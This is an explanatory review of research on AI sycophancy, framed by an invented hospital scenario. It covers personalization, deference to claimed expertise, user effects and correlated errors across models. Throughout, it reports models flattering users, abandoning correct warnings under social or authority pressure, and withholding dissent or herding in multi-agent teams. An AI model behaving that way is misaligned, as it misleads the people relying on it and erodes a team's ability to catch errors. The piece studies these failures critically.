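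In debates, where Kelley and Riedl treat the model as a peer, the judge rated personalized replies as more open to the user's position in 70 percent of pairs. They also had one model defend a position through ten rounds of objections. Giving the model a description of its opponent did not make it abandon the position significantly more often, but it did so more often when the objections drew on the opponent's life, values and family. Kelley and Riedl think personalization strengthens the behavior the model's role calls for, such as diagnosing as an adviser or trying to get along as a peer.

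The experiments do not establish that explanation, though it is plausible. The researchers changed the task along with the role and never asked the same question of a model described once as an adviser and once as a colleague. They also counted hedging as openness in the debates. Personalized advice contained more hedging too, in 70 percent of pairs, but there they treated it as a matter of tone. Some of the apparent difference between adviser and peer may therefore come from what they measured. The researchers also class a second ten-round test as a peer setting, although in it they instructed the model to help a client reach a goal.

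Kelley and Riedl found that, on questions with known answers, giving models a description of the user did not systematically make them agree more, although a user's wrong opinion made them less accurate on law and philosophy questions. This seems to conflict with Meta's results, in which a profile raised inappropriate agreement on factual claims by about five points. The results probably differ because Kelley and Riedl assigned descriptions at random, whereas Meta's messages fitted the person in the profile. Including the nurse's age and temperament in a profile may not affect how an assistant answers a question about blood thinners. Including his admiration for this surgeon is more dangerous, because it is directly relevant to whether she will have checked.

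### What happens when the assistant is a colleague

A hospital might present an assistant as a team member so that staff feel comfortable using it. If Kelley and Riedl are right, this could make a personalized assistant easier to talk out of a correct warning. The nurse could reply that he has worked with this surgeon for nine years and has never seen her miss anything. This kind of personal appeal persuaded the model in the debates, but it is weak evidence about the tablet because the surgeon cannot check something that nobody has told her.

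Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested models as colleagues but did not personalize them. Each model played a senior associate on an audit team and made estimates, such as how much money a manufacturer should set aside for customers who would not pay. Someone then told the model that its estimate was too high or too low, without giving new evidence. Across 12 model settings, the models shifted their estimates when that person was the partner in charge, a fellow associate or a reviewer from another firm. In most settings, they did not shift when the person was the client's finance chief.

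The models seem to have resisted challenges from someone with an obvious interest in the answer more than challenges from someone with little authority. When the challenger also offered a career benefit, the models changed their estimates less and described the offer as a threat to their independence. This is reassuring about crude pressure but not about teams, where the person who is wrong is usually a well-meaning colleague, such as a surgeon who is mistakenly sure that the patient stopped his tablets.

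### Does the user's rank matter?

If models defer to experts, a surgeon's assistant would challenge the surgeon less than a nurse's assistant would challenge the nurse. The evidence is mixed. In the exam-question experiment by Wang and colleagues, the models agreed with users who called themselves beginners about as often as with users who claimed to be advanced, with a difference of at most 4.4 percent in any model.

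*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models generally defer more to users who claim more expertise, though the pattern differed between models. In GPT-5.4, claimed expertise had more effect when the model was unsure of its own answer. This is partly reasonable, because someone who doesn't know an answer should give weight to an expert who might know it.

Deferring is harder to defend when the model would otherwise have answered correctly. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, added wrong hints to medical exam questions that three small models had answered correctly without them. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, the models' accuracy fell to between 15 and 34 percent. The same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided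 Steering* (2026) reports that several authorities making the same wrong claim swayed models more than a single authority did.

The physician in these hints was a third party, not the user. An assistant can therefore defer to someone outside the conversation, which matters for a junior team member. If the nurse types that the surgeon and the anesthetist both consider the plan safe, his assistant may agree with them despite his doubts. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), the models deferred more to human experts than to friends or other AI models. Such an assistant could reproduce the authority gradient before the nurse has spoken to anyone, without flattering him. None of these experiments combined a user's rank with a long personal history, so nobody knows whether the two effects add together.

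### How large the effect is in current models

Meta's estimate is the best single one for a widely used assistant: a profile of the user adds seven unwarranted agreements per hundred messages that invite them. The true figure could be several times higher, as Jain and colleagues found for three models, or close to zero. When the profile is relevant to the question, it fairly consistently increases unwarranted agreement, but the size of the increase depends mostly on which model the assistant uses.

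Newer models have not improved uniformly. In Meta's test, the profile added about 18 points to inappropriate agreement for GPT-4o and only 3 for GPT-5.2. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed inappropriately far less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the profile raised its rate more. The profile also tended to affect smaller, cheaper models more than larger ones from the same company, adding about 10 points for GPT-5 Mini, for example. A hospital that chose a cheap model for routine questions might therefore get a more sycophantic one.

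Companies have since released newer models than those in Meta's test. The test also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that many models can do before they answer, which might help a model notice that a claim is wrong, or might help it justify agreeing. The results are therefore a poor guide to exactly how often an assistant sold today agrees too readily.

The results suggest that turning off memory would often reduce inappropriate agreement less than choosing a different model. GPT-4o Mini agreed inappropriately 41 percent of the time when it knew nothing about the user, while Claude 4.6 Opus did so 0.5 percent of the time with a full profile. Before relying on such a low rate, a hospital should test whether the model also argues with correct warnings.

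## What does an agreeable assistant do to its user's judgment?

An assistant's agreement is harmless if its user ignores it. The nurse in the invented case could read that the surgeon has almost certainly checked the blood thinner and still worry about the tablet. Researchers have tested how much agreement changes people by giving them chatbots that agree to different degrees, then measuring what they believe or choose. The results seem to conflict. People became surer of themselves after discussing a quarrel or politics with a chatbot that took their side. But people who discussed a range of mostly economic decisions with a chatbot that also leaned their way moved away from their first inclination and made smaller errors.

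### Surer of being right after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In one dispute, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, and his brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, cries for the rest of the day. Participants read a reply that either took the man's side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

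| Experiment | People | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

(The last two columns give the difference between the agreeable and disapproving versions, in points on a seven-point scale.)

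The effects were smallest in the live chat, the closest of the three to ordinary use. They also appeared in what participants wrote, not only in their ratings. In the imagined disputes, 75 percent of participants who had read the disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault when writing to the other person, compared with 50 percent of those who had read the agreeable one.

A warm tone did not change these effects. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Reminding hospital staff that they are talking to a machine may therefore do little to protect them.

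The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, which makes the size of these effects hard to interpret. The researchers left one out partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. According to the full instructions in an earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues, the disapproving chatbot had to treat whatever the user had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." In the live chat it did this to everyone, including people who had behaved well. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so nobody knows how many of the 800 participants deserved the criticism. The disapproving chatbot may have made blameless people doubt themselves, which could explain some of the difference in conviction.

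In the counts that Cheng and colleagues published with an earlier version of the same research, 11 AI models affirmed what the person asking had done in 87 percent of cases on average, while human advisers did so in 39 percent. The models were therefore more than twice as likely to affirm the user. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says a chatbot is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's point of view, but the 49 is a difference in percentage points.

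Those percentages leave out replies that took no clear side, which were about 70 percent of replies from both people and models. With all replies included, models explicitly affirmed the user about 25 percent of the time and people about 12 percent, still a ratio of roughly two to one. But the human replies came from professional advice columnists and the most popular comments on Reddit. A colleague who has to work with the person the next day may well be gentler than either.

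### Political opinions and one-sided facts

Political attitudes also shifted when chatbots took the user's side. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans. In the first, participants discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, questioned them or had no special instructions, while a control group talked about owning dogs and cats (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Later experiments added newer models and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

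Short conversations with a chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain when researchers had told it to affirm them, and less extreme and less certain when it questioned them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which reviews the study, reports that chatbots without special instructions, which seem to be the kind people would normally use, had no effect on attitudes.

The third experiment tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, while others validated or disagreed with the user without giving facts. The one-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme and certain, and validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. An accurate but one-sided list of reasons to operate could therefore still sway a surgeon who is wary of flattery. Rathje and colleagues also found that people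 saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased.

People already tend to look for evidence that fits their first idea, and an assistant can make this easier. In a puzzle published by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a hidden rule and try out other sets of three to discover it. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" may test 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits and feel surer of the guess. But the rule is that the numbers increase, and only a test that breaks the guessed pattern, such as 1, 7, 30, would reveal the mistake. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied people solving a similar puzzle with a chatbot. Their results suggest that AI can strengthen the habit of seeking confirmation.

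An agreeable assistant can make even a careful user overconfident. Suppose the surgeon thinks there is a 70 percent chance that her plan is safe. She believes her assistant endorses 90 percent of safe plans and 30 percent of unsafe ones, so when it endorses hers, she correctly calculates from those rates that the chance is now about 88 percent. But if the assistant actually endorses 80 percent of unsafe plans, its endorsement justifies an estimate of only 72 percent. If she asks again in different words and counts the second endorsement as new evidence, her estimate will rise to 95 percent, even though she has learned almost nothing about whether the plan is safe.

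United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs perfectly on new evidence and a sycophantic AI that affirms each hunch. Each affirmation leads the user to propose a bolder version, which the AI affirms in turn. Even this ideal reasoner can spiral into a false belief, so the danger does not depend on poor reasoning. Because the model had no human participants, it cannot show how often this happens to real people.

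### A sycophantic chatbot that moved people toward each other

The best evidence against the worry comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included working out a taxpayer's bill, forecasting a company's earnings and choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most of the decisions affected how much money the participants received.

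Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then made their final choice immediately. For others, they first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot styled after ordinary consumer products, or with one that was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The suggested opening message told the chatbot which way the participant leaned, so it could agree with them.

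About 62 percent of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, and the rest opposed it. The chatbot was also more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks.

People nevertheless moved away from their leanings. Without a chat, people who leaned toward a higher answer ended up about 1.03 standard deviations above those who leaned toward a lower one. After the ordinary chat, this gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though only 10 of these reductions were statistically significant, even by a lenient standard. It clearly grew in only one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee. On tasks with a correct answer, errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the chat.

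Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82 percent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. It pulled them toward the middle instead, and only 10 percent of the experts had predicted a pull that large.

Random changes of mind could account for part of the effect. If nearly everyone who leans toward yes in a yes-or-no choice chooses it, random changes can only reduce that number, which makes the two groups look more alike even if nobody has learned anything. When the researchers replaced the choices in the three yes-or-no tasks with people's stated certainty, the overall effect fell from 0.22 to 0.13 standard deviations. The smaller effect is still clearly different from zero, and random changes of mind would not have made people more accurate.

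When the chatbot was instructed to build confidence, 77 percent of the arguments it raised were supporting ones, and the extra sycophancy canceled the benefit, leaving the gap between the two groups about the same as with no chat at all. This chatbot also made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary chatbot did and reduced their errors by less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. This comes close to entrenchment, because people gained confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

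Across the tasks and both chatbots, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of arguments supporting the user was associated with about 0.11 standard deviations less movement toward the middle. On that trend, the benefit would disappear when roughly 80 percent of a chatbot's arguments supported the user. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and none was as one-sided as the chatbot instructed to build confidence. But those models had no stored profile of the user. Nobody has measured how far a year of the nurse's conversations would move an ordinary assistant toward that 80 percent.

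### How both sets of results can be true

The experiments gave people different chatbots, compared them with different alternatives and asked about different subjects:

| Chatbot | Compared with | Subject | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to approve (Cheng and colleagues) | A chatbot told to disapprove | Personal conflicts | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
| Told to affirm (Rathje and colleagues) | A chat about pets | Politics | More extreme and more certain |
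| Ordinary (Rathje and colleagues) | A chat about pets | Politics | None found |
| Ordinary style (Conlon and Schwardmann) | No chat | 30 decisions | Choices closer together, smaller errors |
| Told to build confidence (Conlon and Schwardmann) | No chat | 30 decisions | No clear change in choices |
| Told to affirm (Ibrahim and colleagues) | A neutral chatbot | Personal conflicts | No more blame for the other person |

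The last row is from a study of 1,099 people that Ibrahim and colleagues ran alongside their main experiments. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. This does not directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right, but it suggests that some of the effect they found came from the disapproving chatbot lowering people's opinion of their own conduct, not just from the agreeable one raising it.

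The right comparison for a hospital depends on what the assistant replaces. If the nurse would otherwise have spent the evening doubting alone, he should be compared with someone who had no chat, and even an agreeable assistant might help by reminding him how slowly some patients clear blood thinners. If he would otherwise have phoned the anesthetist, the assistant has replaced someone who might have objected honestly and told him to speak up. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues is closer to this second case, although few anesthetists would call the nurse's conduct morally unacceptable.

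Subject matter probably explains some of the rest. A person who has just read about an unfamiliar investment problem has little to defend and has probably overlooked something, so almost any competent conversation will bring up a neglected point. In a quarrel or a political argument, people have usually rehearsed their case and care about being right. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more damage where someone's identity or ego is involved, and they cite the studies of politics and personal conflict as signs of this. Their own results do not show it, since the effect was about the same for moral and non-moral tasks, but sharing $3 with a stranger involves little ego.

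A surgeon's plan has features of both the investor's case and the quarreler's. Facts about clotting and kidneys can show that it is wrong, but it is also her own plan, and the team knows that. No randomized controlled experiment has tested how an agreeable assistant affects a professional's own high-stakes decision, so we can only guess whether she would behave more like the investor or the quarreler.

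The two sets of experiments had opposite main findings but similar results on what influences people. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments on politics, one-sided facts influenced attitudes more than validation did. In Conlon and Schwardmann's work on the 30 decisions, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than agreement or flattery did, and flattery predicted them worst. For a company, changing how its assistant selects evidence would therefore matter more than removing its compliments.

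This also suggests that an agreeable assistant is most dangerous when the user is missing a fact that only a colleague knows. The ordinary chatbot helped because it gave users useful information about taxes and investments that they had missed, even while agreeing with them. An assistant can also supply general knowledge about blood thinners, but it can't supply the fact that this patient mentioned a tablet, because only the nurse heard it. The assistant then has no new information to offset its agreement.

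These experiments measured what people thought or chose directly after the chat. None of them tested the second half of entrenchment, which is unwillingness to revise. A test could have a colleague present a new and inconvenient fact after the chat, then measure whether users of the agreeable chatbot were slower to change their minds.

### Three weeks of agreement

Most of this evidence comes from conversations lasting a few minutes, but a personalized assistant may advise the same person for years. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest experiment so far, as part of a set of five studies with 3,075 participants. In one of the five, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt they had discussed the matter enough and expected a conversation with someone close to them to take more effort. Both effects were slightly larger when that person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic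 partner.

In the long study, researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to have 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no conversations. They chose situations in which approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. To make the neutral chatbot, they removed validating phrases from a language model's ordinary replies.

By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people with the neutral chatbot. They also said they were more likely to act on its advice, and they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. If something similar happened at work, the nurse might gradually find his assistant easier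 to consult than the anesthetist.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt about as well understood by others as people who used the neutral one, and they showed no loss of intellectual humility by comparison. They also did not rate themselves more favorably against the average person than the neutral group did, although Rathje and colleagues had found that effect after much shorter conversations about politics. They were more certain of their views than people who used the challenging chatbot, but not reliably more so than people who used the neutral one.

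That last result weakens the case for entrenchment. If agreement steadily hardened people's opinions, three weeks of it should have left them surer than three weeks of neutral conversation did. Perhaps a challenging chatbot makes people less sure and an agreeable one mostly leaves their confidence unchanged, which would also fit the findings of Cheng and colleagues.

The study tested repeated agreement on personal dilemmas, not work, with a chatbot that forgot each conversation when it ended. Even so, people felt better understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed. Ibrahim and colleagues expect memory to strengthen that feeling, because people have less to explain to an assistant that remembers their history. This could happen even if the assistant was not sycophantic.

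### Do people want an assistant that agrees?

Several experiments suggest that users like sycophancy, so the problem may not correct itself through users abandoning sycophantic assistants. Participants in the studies by Cheng and colleagues rated agreeable replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

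But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly preferred their ordinary chatbot to the more sycophantic version. Participants rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, and the second could easily be due to chance, but they still count against the idea that users always want more agreement than they get.

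In one experiment from *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, by Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain of Duke University, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, but they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the one without special instructions.

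People seem to dislike getting less agreement than they are used to, but to gain little from getting more. This would explain why users preferred a sycophantic chatbot to one stripped of validating phrases in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, but did not prefer it to one in the style of ordinary products in Conlon and Schwardmann's. Companies may already offer close to the level of agreement their users like best, though that level could still be too high for an operating room.

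When Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly push for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version, which people liked least, was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the version without instructions and 9 percent for the most sycophantic one. A hospital that chose an assistant by asking staff which they preferred could therefore reject the one most likely to maintain a correct warning under pressure.

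The four versions did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions, but the accuracy-first one was more likely than the ordinary one to leave them less confident. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with the chatbots' feedback, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably either. With about 50 people per version, both experiments could have missed a modest effect.

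### What a profile can do without the user's opinions

Personalization has measurable benefits too, and an assistant can provide them without knowing what its user believes. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) asked 331 people to write a marketing plan for an invented company selling lab-grown meat. They randomly assigned each person a generic, partly personalized or fully personalized assistant. The fully personalized assistant had a summary of the person's psychological traits and creative ability, and notes from an AI-led interview about their marketing experience and working style.

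People with the fully personalized assistant wrote better plans than people with the generic one. A language model graded the plans, and its scores matched those of 200 human experts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. The researchers also compared the plans in pairs and ranked them with a rating system used in chess. The ratings imply that a plan written with the fully personalized assistant would beat one written with the generic assistant about 61 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no benefit. The partly personalized assistant did not clearly improve the plans.

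Kelley and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to better attention and reasoning during the conversation. Only about a third of the personalized assistant's replies were recognizably tailored to the user's profile, mostly in the first three turns, compared with 8 percent of the generic assistant's. But 72 percent of people with the generic assistant also thought it had adapted to their preferences, so a hospital could not rely on its staff to notice how much an assistant was adjusting to them.

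The marketing trial gives some reason to expect that an assistant fitted only to the nurse's experience and working style would be more useful to him than a generic one. But it also left people more confident and more trusting of the assistant. A marketing plan has no single right answer, and the trial did not test whether the extra trust would make people slower to catch the assistant's mistakes.

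## Can separate assistants lead a whole team into the same mistake?

An assistant's mistake does limited harm when only one member of a team believes it, because the others can object. When the whole team believes the same mistake, nobody is left to object. Simple arithmetic shows how much a shared source of error can harm a team.

### Three people and one common source

Suppose three people each judge correctly in 80 percent of cases, and their mistakes are independent, so one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. All three are right in 51.2 percent of cases (0.8³), and exactly two are right in 38.4 percent (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is therefore right in 89.6 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for any one member. All three are wrong in 0.8 percent of cases (0.2³).

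Now suppose that in half of all cases the three follow the same source, such as one AI model, which is also right 80 percent of the time. In those cases they are right or wrong together. The majority is then right in 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 89.6 = 84.8 percent of all cases, and all three are wrong in 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 10.4 percent.

| How the three judge | Majority right | Majority wrong, one member right | All three wrong |
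|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 89.6% | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| Half the time from a source that is right 80% of the time | 84.8% | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| Half the time from a source that is right 95% of the time | 92.3% | 4.8% | 2.9% |

When the three members rely on a common source, the majority's accuracy falls by about five points, but unanimous errors become 13 times as common. These are the worst errors because nobody is left to object. When the three judge independently and the majority is wrong, one member has the right answer 92 percent of the time, so a leader who asks for doubts can still correct the decision. With the common source, that falls to 32 percent. In the remaining cases all three members are wrong, so checklists and training in speaking up can do little.

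The last row of the table is harder to judge. A source that is right 95 percent of the time makes the team right more often, so a hospital would have good reason to use it, but it also makes unanimous errors more than three times as common as with no source. These errors would become rarer than with no source only if the source were right more than 99.2 percent of the time.

Members can't tell from their own agreement which situation they are in. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong. Three independent members would agree in 52 percent of cases, and 98.5 percent of their unanimous answers would be right. With the 80 percent source, they would agree in 76 percent of cases, but only 86 percent of their unanimous answers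 would be right.

### When one right answer can spread

Even when someone has the right answer, the group may not adopt it. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* offers a mathematical model of when it will. Members of a large group choose between a right and a wrong answer over several rounds. Each has a private view but sees only what some of the others state publicly. The outcome depends on three rates:

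- The withholding rate, c, is the chance that a member who privately disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- The internalization rate, a, is the chance that a member who has done this also comes to believe that answer.
- The net correction rate, g, is the average number of colleagues whom each lone dissenter wins over by speaking, minus the chance that the dissenter switches to the wrong answer. If each dissenter wins over 0.8 colleagues on average and has a 0.2 chance of switching, g is 0.6.

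Imagine a very large group in which almost everyone is wrong and 100 scattered members are right. Everyone those 100 can see disagrees with them. In one round, 100 × c of them withhold their view, and a fraction a of these come to believe the wrong answer, so the right side loses 100 × c × a people. The other 100 × (1 − c) speak, and the right side gains 100 × (1 − c) × g. It grows if the gain is larger than the loss:

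(1 − c) × g > c × a

Adding c × g to both sides gives g > c × (g + a), so the right answer can spread only if the withholding rate, c, is below the threshold c* = g/(g + a).

With g = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 55 percent, when a = 0.5, and 0.6/1.5, or 40 percent, when a = 0.9. Suppose members withhold half the time, which is about how often airline crew members recalled staying silent. When a = 0.5, a group of 100 people who are right loses 25 and gains 30, so it grows by about 5 percent a round. When a = 0.9, it loses 45 and gains 30, so it shrinks until no one holds the right answer. Members stay silent equally often in both cases, but more of the silent members keep their doubts when a = 0.5.

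An agreeable assistant might raise the internalization rate, though nobody has measured this. If the nurse says nothing about the tablet at the morning briefing, and his assistant then tells him he was right not to delay everyone, he may no longer have any doubts to raise at the next pause.

Members in the model also reconsider only when they see someone disagree, so a group in which everyone is wrong stays wrong even if nobody withholds anything. This may be why convergence is harder to repair than withholding. The model's threshold assumes that each member sees at least three others, so it does not strictly apply to a team of three.

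### Tests on teams of AI agents

The paper reports tests of the model on nine language models, mostly in teams of five agents. In the main task, the agents formed a hiring panel. Their shared briefing favored the weaker candidate, but their combined private notes favored the stronger one, a setup known as a hidden profile. In each of three rounds, every agent gave a public and a private recommendation and could reveal one note.

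The researchers told some teams to answer honestly and others to value agreement, and gave the rest no instruction. Agents withheld more when told to value agreement. The further a team's withholding rate rose above its own threshold, the less the team gained from discussion compared with a simple vote. The same pattern appeared in another hidden-profile test and in a set of medical diagnoses, but the pattern was unclear in a test that required combining facts from several texts.

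When the researchers forced agents to always state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. Forcing them to state their private answer helped only one of four models, because the other three models' private and public answers already matched. Models that reason step by step before answering withheld less than the others, but they more often adopted the majority's answer privately too and tended to reveal notes that supported their own choice. Telling people to be honest may likewise achieve little if they have already persuaded themselves.

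These results may not carry over to people. An AI agent does not risk its career or a surgeon's anger by disagreeing, and the researchers do not claim that its private answer is a belief. They count an answer as internalized if the agent gives the majority's answer both publicly and privately in the same round. This requires much less than a person slowly coming to believe what they have said.

Teams also recovered from a wrong majority more often than the model predicted. They recovered when hidden clues became part of the shared evidence, a process the equations don't include. This may be the most important way to recover in an operating room, where the nurse's remark about the tablet could matter more than his opinion of the plan.

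AI agents may also follow a crowd more readily than people do. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), populations of agents from 13 models recommended songs from a list of 48. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. By one measure, seeing these counts moved their choices away from independent judgment about four to nine times as far as in a similar experiment with people, and the AI populations were worse at correcting themselves. The comparison is rough, since the agents read lyrics and the people heard music. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list also ranked songs by popularity.

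### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying assistants from several companies would probably do less to protect a hospital from shared errors than it expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

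Random choice is a weak baseline, because both people and models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. Still, for a team that relies on its assistants, it makes little difference whether the assistants share an error because of their training or because the question is misleading.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked newer models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. By a standard formula, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

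That estimate may be too pessimistic. Each model made only about 30 errors on the test's 400 pairs of responses, and some of these could be mistakes in the answer key, which would count against all three models at once. Hossain and colleagues found that mislabeled answers barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but a few bad labels matter more when a model makes so few errors. Some evidence also points to real independence. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of a group of lower-scoring models averaged 0.90.

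Mixing strong and weak models gives more independence but less accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. A majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Voting can also reject a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, including about nine-tenths of those the vote got wrong. Some of these correct dissenting answers were probably lucky guesses, but staff who consult several assistants might still learn more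 by asking why one of them disagrees than by counting votes.

Shared errors in AI models do not automatically become shared errors in people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spiro also looked for the models' influence on 179 forecasts that people on a prediction website had updated after ChatGPT's release. The forecasts had moved toward the models' answers, but no further than could be explained by both moving toward the truth. The study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. These forecasters were also more accurate than the models and so had little reason to defer to them.

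### Agreement that people mistake for proof

When the surgeon, the anesthetist and the nurse discuss a plan, each may say that their assistant rated it safe. How much this reassures them depends on how people interpret agreement between AIs. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined an assessment of each car's photos with an assessment of its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

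People who saw that the assessments agreed followed the advice more often, even though agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change people's decisions.

Agreement among AIs can also make people abandon a correct answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70 percent of the time. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When three AIs all contradicted someone who was right, that person kept the correct answer only 21 percent of the time. When one of the three gave the correct answer, the rate was 60 percent. With one dissenting AI, the rate also rose from 42 to 75 percent in a task about reoffending and from 32 to 65 percent in one about dating.

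The researchers did not assign the disagreements at random, so people may have felt surer of themselves in the cases where the AIs disagreed. Deferring to unanimous advice was also often sensible, because the five-AI panels were highly accurate when they agreed. But the size of the difference suggests that one dissenting assistant could keep a person from abandoning a correct judgment, which three assistants with the same error cannot do.

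People are also persuaded when an assistant agrees with their first answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports that when one of two AI helpers confirmed a trivia team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5 percent of the time.

Economists call one version of this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI's answer as independent of her own when both draw on overlapping information, and so counts the shared evidence twice. If the anesthetist and her assistant both learned a rule from the same textbook, the assistant's agreement is little evidence that the rule is right.

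People may not ignore the overlap completely. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) rejected that idea using data from 315 online workers who answered exam questions with AI help. These workers trusted the AI too little. AI help raised their accuracy from 61 to 82 percent, but GPT-4o alone was right 88 percent of the time, while workers using it were right only 85 percent of the time. Deferring more would have made them individually more accurate, but it would also have made their remaining errors more alike, as happens to the team with the 95 percent source.

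### Does tuning each assistant offset a shared error or hide it?

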